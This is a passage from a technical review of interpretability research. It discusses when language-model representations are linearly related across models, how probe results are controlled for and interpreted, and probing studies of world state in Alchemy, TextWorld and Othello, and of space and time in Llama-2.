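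In the middle layers, the probe's favoured answer usually matched the model's for tense and truth, with F1 scores of about 0.9 or higher in both models. For language, the score was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. For opinion versus fact, it was 0.88 in Llama and 0.50 in Gemma, but Gemma gave almost the same probabilities for every sentence, so a probe had little variation to predict.

Llama was poor at distinguishing opinions from facts. Its answers had an F1 score of 0.63 against the correct labels, slightly below the 0.64 it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. A probe could still predict Llama's answers fairly well. Relational linearity therefore concerns how a model answers a question, and those answers may not match the human concept that the question names.

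Changing the answers about truth from True/False to Valid/Invalid or Yes/No made little difference to the probe's success in Llama but a substantial difference in Gemma, especially in the early layers.

These experiments do not test the all-or-none theorem. Llama and Gemma make different predictions, so a property may hold in one and fail in the other without contradicting the theorem. Valer and colleagues also put the instruction before the sentence and a short cue after it, whereas in the theorem the whole query follows the context. The formal property must hold for every possible string, not just for sentences of a few chosen kinds. The theorem covers the final layer, but the property held best in earlier layers. The probe's match to the model's probabilities often worsened in Llama's last layers and always did in Gemma's.

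### When predictions are only nearly equal

Separately trained models almost never make identical predictions. The usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average increase in log loss from using one model's probabilities to predict data drawn from the other. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map relates their embeddings.

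For example, suppose the vocabulary has only four words, "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus", and every context makes one of them almost certain. In the first model, the unembeddings are vectors of length 10, pointing north for "cat", east for "dog", south for "car" and west for "bus". The embedding of each context is a vector of length 1 in the direction of its word. The second model is the same except that the unembeddings of "dog" and "car" are swapped, and so are the embeddings of their contexts.

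Both models give the right word a probability of about 0.9999, and the KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.00045 nats. But the embeddings of the contexts for "cat" and "car" point in opposite directions in the first model and are at right angles in the second. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map can turn the first model's embeddings into the second's.

A linear probe can also separate the contexts for animals from those for vehicles in the first model but not in the second, where the animals lie to the north and south and the vehicles to the east and west. Lengthening the unembeddings from 10 to 20 reduces the divergence to about 0.00000004 nats without moving the embeddings.

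Both models satisfy the diversity condition, so their representations would have to be linearly related if their predictions were exactly equal. Their predictions differ only in which wrong words are least likely. After a context for "cat", the first model ranks "car" last and the second ranks "dog" last. The wrong words all have probabilities below 1 in 20,000, and KL divergence gives such small probabilities very little weight.

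Nielsen and colleagues also found that some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard data set with ten classes, performed similarly well but had very different representations, apparently through a similar mechanism. This construction relies on one answer being nearly certain. Language may be less vulnerable to it because many contexts leave several continuations plausible. In experiments with synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. The theorem shows that similar representations are not guaranteed, but it does not show that large language models usually diverge in this way.

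The distance between the models' scores, also called logits, does provide a guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean score in each context and take the root-mean-square distance between the two models' score vectors. In the four-word example, two scores differ by 10 in every context, so the logit distance is about 14. It doubles when the unembeddings double in length, even though the KL divergence falls.

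Their bound uses the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an exact linear map relates two representations. If s is the logit distance, then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − s²/(dμ),

where μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the scores, in effect the smallest variance among the d directions in which they vary. Two models with a small enough logit distance must therefore have nearly linearly related embeddings. In the four-word example the bound is 0, which guarantees nothing.

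A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no probability in either model falls below some τ:

s² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence

But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 nats would then guarantee only that s² is below about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ is nearly the best possible, so a better proof would not tighten the bound much.

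This matters for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In experiments on synthetic data and images, Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of its linear structure than students trained with the usual method, which minimises KL divergence. On one image data set, attributes that linear probes could read from a logit-trained student were not linearly separable in a student trained with KL divergence. Similar predictions are therefore weak evidence that a concept readable from one model will be readable from another.

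### Masked prediction

BERT, one of the first language models that researchers probed, learned to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. It belongs to Roeder and colleagues' family of models, so two such models with identical predictions also have linearly related final layers if they satisfy the diversity condition. But Cai and Shi (2026) prove in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* that a model with a nearly optimal loss can still have the wrong distribution over whole texts.

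Suppose half of a corpus is code and half is prose, and a model has learned each kind perfectly but treats code as 80% of the corpus. This error multiplies the model's odds of code by four in any context. If the visible words leave the two kinds equally likely, the model gives code a probability of 80% instead of 50%, which hurts its predictions. If the words already make code 99.9% likely, the model's estimate is 99.975%, which makes hardly any difference. When training always leaves enough words visible to reveal the kind of text, the extra loss from the error shrinks exponentially with the number of visible words.

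The remedy is to sometimes hide all or nearly all of the text, so that the loss depends on the overall proportions. In next-token prediction from the start of a text, the loss already depends on them, because the total loss is the loss on the whole text. The error would add about 0.22 nats per text to that loss, or only 0.0002 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. Cai and Shi study distributions and make no claim about representations. Their result is another reason to doubt that a nearly optimal loss determines everything a masked model has learned.

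### Hidden layers

Researchers mostly use probes and sparse autoencoders on the middle layers. The argument from dot products does not apply there, because several nonlinear layers separate those activations from the scores. Nelson and colleagues prove a result for hidden layers by assuming that the later layers do not distort distances much.

Split a network at some hidden layer, so that e maps an input to its activation and r, the rest of the network, maps the activation to the output. A second training run gives e′ and r′. If both runs produce the same output for every input, then r′(e′(x)) = r(e(x)). Where r′ has an inverse, the second run's activation is what one gets by applying r and then undoing r′:

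e′(x) = r′⁻¹(r(e(x)))

If r and r′ preserve distances exactly, so does the combined map from e(x) to e′(x). A map that preserves all distances also preserves angles, so the angles within the two hidden representations agree.

The theorem allows some distortion. Suppose the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + δ, a property known as being locally bi-Lipschitz. A rigid map then matches the two hidden representations to within

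ε = C√(2δ + δ²),

where C does not depend on δ. The square root makes this a demanding requirement. A distortion of 1% gives an error of 0.14C, and a distortion of 10% gives 0.46C.

Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction on small autoencoders for images of handwritten digits. They limited the distortion by changing the slope of the activation function, and autoencoders trained from different seeds agreed better when the distortion was smaller. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to test in practice, but note that several common regularisation techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

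The condition is strong for language models. Later layers that discard information map different activations to the same output, which shrinks the distance between them to zero. For example, a probe might read a detail about a city from a middle layer even though that detail has no effect on the next token. The theorem could not guarantee that another model would represent the detail in the same way, because the later layers would violate the condition along that direction. The tolerance ε also applies only to the hidden representations. The training runs must still reach an exact minimum of the loss, so the theorem does not cover models whose predictions are merely close.

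Even where the theorem applies, the remaining rotation still mixes coordinates. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on the representation, independent component analysis can remove this ambiguity except for the order and signs of the coordinates. For the two Pythia-160M models described earlier, independent component analysis reduced matching error only about a quarter as much as the best rigid map did.

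## Probes, their controls, and objects described in a text

Researchers usually use probes to investigate which concepts a hidden layer contains, something that theorems about equivalent models do not establish. To find out whether a model distinguishes nouns from verbs, for example, they take sentences in which linguists have labelled every word, run them through the model with its weights frozen, and save each word's activation at some layer. They then fit a small classifier to predict the label from the activation, and measure its accuracy on sentences not used to fit it.

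A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation and W and b are fitted parameters. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a common nonlinear probe, adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(W₂ReLU(W₁h)). Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the score depends on the probe and its labelled data as well as on the model and its training data. He gives the example of an accuracy of 87.8%, which means little unless we know what else could have achieved it.

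Always guessing the most common label may do nearly as well as a probe on a trained network. The same probe on an untrained network may also do nearly as well, because random weights still pass on a good deal of information about the input. The word "the" produces a different vector from "dog" even in an untrained network, and a probe can learn which vector goes with which label.

### Control tasks and selectivity

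A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may owe more to the probe's training than to the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early recurrent language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it for every occurrence, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags from text, so to predict them a probe has to identify the word from its activation and memorise its tag.

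Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger MLP gained only 0.1 points on the real tags but memorised far more of the random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word each word grammatically depends on, an MLP scored 92.3%. It scored 93.0% on a control in which each word was randomly assigned one rule for all its occurrences, which was to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

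Selectivity can also reveal an effect of training when a random-weights baseline nearly matches the trained network's accuracy. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's recurrent layers with untrained ones and kept its word vectors. A linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. On random tags, the probe's accuracy was 75.7% for the untrained network and only 65.2% for ELMo's second layer. Words were harder to identify from the trained layer, yet the probe did slightly better on the real tags, so it must have relied more on something other than the word's identity.

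The same figures show a weakness in the random-tag control. One probe design did better on random tags with some representations than with others, so success on them does not depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also challenges the assumption that it does, using a method that extracts labels by prompting a model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. A representation from which words are easy to identify makes any word-by-word labelling easier to learn, including a random one.

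Random word tags also don't suit every property. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to construct such a control for a property of a whole sentence. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run (patching) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position still helps predict the label but nothing else about the state does. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

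*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Suppose almost every text about France in a data set is in French. A probe that detects only the language will predict *in France* well and random labels badly, so it will be highly selective without detecting anything about the place. Random labels can reveal memorisation, but revealing this mistake requires texts that separate language from place, such as English texts about Paris and French texts about Montreal.

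### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. If probing means measuring how much information a representation R carries about a property T, they argue, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T given R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T given R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the representation. A real probe q is never better than ideal, so its average log loss, H_q(T given R), is at least as large as H(T given R). This gives a lower bound:

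I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T given R)

For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits and a probe on a multilingual version of BERT left 0.23 bits, so the estimated bound is 3.38 bits. A better probe can only bring the bound closer to the true value. On this view, one should always use the best probe available, and it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task.

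Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe often labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made less often. They suspected that the MLP had combined two cues, the final -s and the word's status as a name, into a distinction that ELMo might not make. Pimentel and colleagues instead see such errors as a reason to use an even better probe. They also object that the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation, and that memorisation is part of knowing a language.

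Under this definition, a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but none about the model if no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. This condition almost certainly holds when the activations are vectors of real numbers. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so they carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. The same is true for an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct.

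Real probes don't behave this way. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. If the word can be recovered from a BERT activation, that activation must carry at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. Yet BERT gave better results on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. The information was available in principle, but the probe couldn't learn to extract all of it from about 73,000 training words.

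Representations therefore differ in how easily a reader can extract a property from them, and Pimentel and colleagues urged others to define this ease more rigorously. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one measure, the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe shortens the message, but the length of the probe's own description also counts, so a complicated probe that memorises arbitrary tags has no advantage over a list of them. The choice of control may matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. According to Belinkov, later work found the criteria of Hewitt and Liang and of Pimentel and colleagues to be almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

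Linear readability matters particularly in a transformer because each layer begins by applying matrices to the residual stream. If a linear probe can read a concept, the next layer could use it without first decoding it, but the probe's success does not show that the layer does so.

### Beakers, chests and keys

A word's part of speech depends heavily on the word itself, but the state of an object in a story may not be written anywhere in the text. If a chest contains only a key and the next sentence is "You pick up the key", the chest is now empty, although that sentence doesn't mention it. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether such facts can be read from a model's activations. They were replying to an argument they attribute to Bender and Koller (2020), that a model trained only on language cannot represent meaning.

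"Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models" used BART and T5, two transformers in which an encoder turns a text into activations and a decoder writes a continuation from them. Both models were trained further on two kinds of text and then frozen. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green"), then give human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing. TextWorld texts are transcripts of computer-generated games in which a player explores rooms, opens containers and moves things.

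The possible facts are propositions such as *the chest is open* or *the key is in the chest*. Each is true, false or unknown, given the text so far. For example, *the old key fits the door* is unknown until the player finds out whether it does. In Alchemy, the text always determines whether each proposition is true or false.

The probe has three parts:

- An embedder writes the proposition as a sentence, runs it through the same frozen encoder and averages the resulting vectors.
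- A localiser selects the activations where the answer might be and averages those. In Alchemy they come from the opening description of the beaker, and in TextWorld from every mention of the object.
- A linear classifier compares the two averages and chooses a truth value.

In Alchemy, the localiser selects words from the opening description. These words give only the original contents, but their activations can also reflect later instructions because the encoder is bidirectional.

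Li, Nye and Andreas counted a whole state as correct only if the probe got every proposition about it right. They also scored individual beakers and, in TextWorld, individual objects and pairs of objects.

| Source of the answers | Alchemy, whole state (%) | Alchemy, per beaker (%) | TextWorld, whole state (%) | TextWorld, per object or pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with further training | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
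| T5 without further training | 4.3 | 74.1 | 38.9 | 94.3 |
| Trained only on these texts | 1.5 | 62.8 | 14.4 | 81.2 |
| Random weights | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
| Assuming nothing has changed | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| Guessing the most common state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

T5's advantage looks large for whole states but much smaller for single objects. Accuracy is 10.6 points higher than with random weights for one beaker, and 15.1 points higher than guessing the most common state for one TextWorld object or pair. Whole-state scores magnify small differences in accuracy on single objects. If errors on seven beakers were independent, 75.5% accuracy per beaker would give about 14% for all seven, and 64.9% would give about 5%.

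Most beakers never change, however, so the scores per beaker hide how well the probe does on the ones that do, which matter most. With BART, whose overall score per beaker was 75.0%, the probe was right about 86.7% of the beakers that the instructions left alone and 55.4% of those they altered. The no-change rule gets every altered beaker wrong, so the second figure is better evidence of tracking than the overall average. It is not conclusive, because 63.2% of the probe's wrong answers were "empty", and some of its successes may reflect a cruder rule that a beaker someone has touched is probably empty. Accuracy also fell with the number of instructions, from 88.7% of beakers after one to 66.6% after four.

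Most of the benefit came from T5's original training on ordinary text. A probe recovered whole TextWorld states with 38.9% accuracy from T5 without further training, compared with 14.4% from a network trained only on the game transcripts.

Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the probe. BART's accuracy per beaker fell from 75.0% to 45.7% when the researchers replaced its own encoding of an English sentence about the beaker's contents with a hand-made list of numbers, one per colour, which a small trained network turned into a vector. BART's activations had a simpler relationship to the sentence encoding than to the list of colours and amounts. A full BART decoder trained to write out the final state from the activations got 53.5% of whole Alchemy states right, compared with 7.55% for the linear probe and 0% for a decoder on random weights. The activations therefore contained much information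 about the state that the linear probe could not extract.

### Where the state is, and whether the decoder uses it

The researchers changed the localiser to see which words carry an object's state. In Alchemy, the probe predicted a beaker's final contents best from the activations of that beaker's own opening description, especially the colour word. With activations from another beaker's description, it did barely better than guessing the most common state. This is a further control, because a probe that had learned only general patterns in the data, such as a tendency for beakers to end up empty, would have done about as well from the wrong beaker.

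The separation was much weaker in TextWorld. Reading one object's state from mentions of a different, randomly chosen object lowered T5's accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2%. A probe can therefore read the chest's state almost as accurately from an activation for "old key" as from one for "chest". This rules out a simple picture in which the model stores each object's state only at mentions of that object. The two objects may still have separate directions, since one vector can carry several facts along different directions.

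Li, Nye and Andreas then intervened on the encoder's activations. They encoded two Alchemy texts that had the same opening but different final instructions, one to drain the first beaker completely and the other to drain the second. In the first encoding, they replaced the activations for the second beaker's description with those from the other encoding, creating a combination that no text had produced. If the activations represent the beakers' contents, the decoder should now generate instructions consistent with both beakers being empty, so none should pour from or drain either.

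With the mixed encoding, 75.4% of T5's continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original encodings. For BART, the figures were 57.7% with the mixed encoding and 20.4% and 16.1% with the originals. The effect is strong but incomplete, since 93.0% of T5's continuations from the first original encoding were consistent with the one beaker that was empty there.

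This is evidence that the decoder uses the information about the beakers in these activations. It doesn't show that the decoder uses the directions that the linear probe found, because the swap replaced whole activations. The researchers were cautious for other reasons. They left open whether a model's mistakes in writing come from mistakes in its representation of the state. Even in the best case, the probe recovered little more than half of the complete states, in situations that most people would find very simple.

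In reply to Bender and Koller, the experiments refute the claim that training on text cannot produce any representation of a described situation. Li, Nye and Andreas claim to have found meaning only in this narrow sense. A handful of beakers is much simpler than the situations in Bender and Koller's thought experiments, such as building a coconut catapult, and Li, Nye and Andreas left such richer worlds to future work.

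### Othello and the choice of labels

A board game offers a cleaner test, because the rules determine the whole state from the list of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million computer-generated games of Othello, with legal moves chosen at random. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps between two of the player's own. The transformer received only the names of the squares played, such as "E3", and had to predict the next one.

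Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games cannot explain the low error rate, because a network trained with all games starting from one of the four possible opening moves removed still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on the full range of games.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 25.4% on the untrained one. This difference made it unlikely that the nonlinear probe had computed the board state by itself. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

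In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with the labels from the earlier Othello example, which mark a disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes had failed with the colour labels, although nonlinear probes had reached 98.7% accuracy. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer.

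Arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc labeled "mine" and −1 for one labeled "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when mt is 1. Suppose a linear probe computes am + bt + c and answers "black" when the result is positive. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding them gives c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, and adding them gives c < 0, so no choice of a, b and c satisfies all four. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, so it succeeds with either set of labels.

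Labelling discs by colour had made the network seem to encode the board only nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues take this as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". People naturally see the discs as black or white, but the rules treat the two players alike, so a network that predicts legal moves needs only one set of calculations if it represents discs relative to the player whose turn it is.

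Researchers who are free to choose labels may also, after enough attempts, find a set that fits only by chance or because its definitions are flexible. The labels "mine" and "yours" have support beyond the probe's accuracy. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. Adding the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations to flip a disc also changed the predicted moves as expected. The predictions then contained an average of 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. The earlier method, which adjusted activations gradually until a nonlinear probe's output matched the new board, left an average of 0.12 errors.

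The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, which the researchers had not expected. A linear probe can identify these discs from the network's activations with an F1 score of up to 97.1, where 100 is perfect. Subtracting this direction again changed the predictions in the expected way, reducing the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. "Just flipped" is easy for a person to understand, but nobody would find it by probing only for the contents of squares.

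### Tracking a state without replaying the game

An eight-layer transformer cannot find the current board by starting from the opening position and applying the moves one at a time. As Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need a layer for each move, and a game can have up to 60. It must use a more parallel method. Empty squares are simple to find, because a square is empty if its name has not appeared in the list of moves, and the first layer's attention heads collect this information. A probe for empty squares is 98.9% accurate after those heads, before the rest of the first layer has run.

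The order of the later steps also differs from the human description, in which one looks at the board and then works out the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right and the first at which the network's leading predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often reached the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be right.

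Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that does not need the full board. Yet changing the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions, leaving 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 without the change. The network seems to combine several methods, or to make a rough prediction first and then refine it using the board. The network uses a board representation that probes can read, but not every prediction depends on it.

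Both studies examined a single small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding of the board, and high similarity between different models' board features. Comparing models gives evidence about whether the representation is reproducible, which a probe on one network cannot provide. Othello is a favourable case, however, because its rules fix the legal moves completely and every model had to learn the same small domain. Models of ordinary text have many more ways to predict well.

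### What a probe can establish

A probe can perfectly predict a property that the model doesn't use. Belinkov describes experiments in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations. However, other work he reviews found that models tend to use properties that have a short description length given their activations, so when a property is easy to extract, there is reason to suspect that the model uses it.

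Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes of circumstance, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Probing tests the first condition, and the experiments with swapped beakers and flipped discs begin to test the others. A controlled probe by itself supports only the claim that a concept is readable with the labels, data and kind of probe the researchers chose.

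## Places, dates and truth as directions in activation space

A row of beakers has few possible states, and a text about them describes every change. The word "Marseille", by contrast, doesn't give the city's latitude, so a model that represents the latitude must have learned it from its training text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world and a timeline from the Llama-2 models, which had not been trained for that purpose.

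*Language Models Represent Space and Time* uses six datasets of names and headlines with known locations or dates. Three contain places, such as lakes, cities, schools and bridges, with one dataset each for the world, the United States and New York City. The other three contain historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. The datasets leave out obscure entries, such as places whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 5,000 views in three years.

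They ran each name through models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and saved the residual-stream activation of its last token at every layer. For n names, these activations form a matrix A with n rows, and the coordinates or dates form a matrix Y. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise the squared error ‖Y − AW‖² plus a penalty λ‖W‖² on large weights. The solution is

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

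The penalty is needed because an activation in the largest model has 8,192 numbers, enough for a probe to memorise a good deal. Gurnee and Tegmark report R² on names that the probe had not seen, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. These are the scores at 60% of the models' depth:

| List | Names | 7B, linear probe | 70B, linear probe | 70B, nonlinear probe |
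|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe, which had a hidden layer of 256 neurons, did almost no better than the linear probe and sometimes did worse. It should have done much better if the model encoded position in a form that a linear probe could not read, as with the colours of Othello discs.

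Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It was higher for larger models, and much higher for Llama-2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, than for Pythia, which was trained on 300 billion. The early layers already carry information about how a name is spelled, so the rise with depth suggests that the network adds geographical information that is hard to read from the spelling alone. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered accuracy.

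### Coordinates or a list of countries

A probe could get a high score even if the model represented no coordinates. If the model has a separate direction for each country, a probe for latitude can weight each direction by the latitude of the middle of that country. The probe would give Lille and Marseille the same latitude, but that error is small on the scale of a world map. The geometry would then come from the labels used to train the probe, and the model would represent only which country each place is in.

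Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection themselves and tested it by leaving out one whole country at a time when fitting the probe. A probe that had merely learned a latitude for each country would have no weight for the missing one. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. Their measure of error is the proportion of names whose predicted positions are closer to the true position than the prediction for the right name is. Random predictions score 0.5. For the 70B model, the errors were:

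| Block left out | Error with the block included | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (songs, films and books) | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year (headlines) | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving out part of the training data barely raised the time probes' error. The error for countries more than doubled but stayed well below the level expected by chance, while the error for New York boroughs came close to that level. The probe usually placed a left-out country in the right direction from the rest of the world but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

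The test does not rule out that the model represents a place's location as a list of the larger regions it belongs to. If the model has directions for *in Western Europe* and *on the Mediterranean*, a probe can learn their weights from Spain and Italy and use them to place France roughly. Gurnee and Tegmark concede this and conjecture that the model actually uses a mesh of reference points at several scales, representing each place as a combination of the nearest ones.

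The probe might also be adding together separate latitude directions for cities and lakes. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one type of place from the world list, the 70B model's error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. For songs, films and books, it rose from 0.159 to 0.271, so the evidence for a single shared timeline is weaker.

### Whether the model uses the map

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs that the model uses the map by searching for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found some that track location or date across every type of name in a list. No one had trained these neurons on coordinates, so the probe's supervision did not produce them.

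One such neuron in the 7B model has a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at different values, which changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. They also set single neurons to zero and, for each one, listed the ten contexts in which the model's loss rose most. For one space neuron, several of these contexts came just before the name of a tropical climate type. For another, several came just before the word "Europe", including one that described Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes.

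These interventions show that the neurons affect some relevant predictions. But a list of the ten worst cases does not give the average effect, and a neuron for tropical climates would produce much the same list as one for latitude.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) responded to the criticism that the map was a mere correlation by intervening on the coordinates. They gave GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) the prompt "[city] is located in the country of" and adjusted the city's activation at the twelfth layer in small steps to move a nonlinear probe's prediction either towards the city's true position or away from it.

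Moving towards the true position raised the model's accuracy by 0.0018, while moving away lowered it by about 0.5, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo was already close to its best performance, so better coordinates could not help much. The asymmetry could also arise because steps towards the true position get smaller as the error shrinks, whereas 80 steps away from it may push the activation far outside its normal range, where the model could fail for reasons unrelated to geography. Random noise made no difference in a related experiment, but Chen and colleagues report no such control for this one.

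In a related experiment, researchers trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's final layer, then moved Tokyo's activation at an earlier layer towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, although not by enough to change its answer. This is what one would expect if later layers use something like position, but the result concerns the classifier's output, not the words GPT-Neo itself would predict.

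Chen and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes predicted coordinates clearly better than linear ones in both GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, which complicates the claim of linearity. These results are not directly comparable with those from Llama-2, because GPT-Neo and DeBERTa are smaller models and Chen and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a prompt instead of taking the last token of the name.

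### Curves that a linear probe flattens

Ridge regression finds the direction that best predicts a quantity the researcher has chosen, such as the year, but it does not show what else the activations represent about time. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) re-analysed Gurnee and Tegmark's release dates and US places in Llama-2-7B with his Manifold Probe, which learns the quantity as well as the direction.

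If z is the year and x the activation, the method looks for a smooth function f and weights w and b that make f(z) as close as possible to w·x + b. It requires f to have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless answer. It then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. A final regression finds the direction u in activation space that goes with each function. Together these describe a curve (or, for places, a surface):

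φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

The most predictable function of time was almost exactly the year, which supports the original finding. But other functions were also predictable, and after a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, the first five separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. In the data on places, one function was easier to predict than latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions each picked out a single US state.

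A year and a decade can both be linearly readable if the timeline curves through a second dimension. For example, years can be rescaled so that 1950 is −1, 1985 is 0 and 2020 is 1, with each year t represented by the point (t, t²). The weights (1, 0) give the year exactly. The weights (0, 1) give low values near 1985 and high values at both ends, so a threshold separates the middle of the period from the rest. The same reasoning applies to the dispute about countries, since a surface that bends enough allows linear probes for both latitude and membership of a state.

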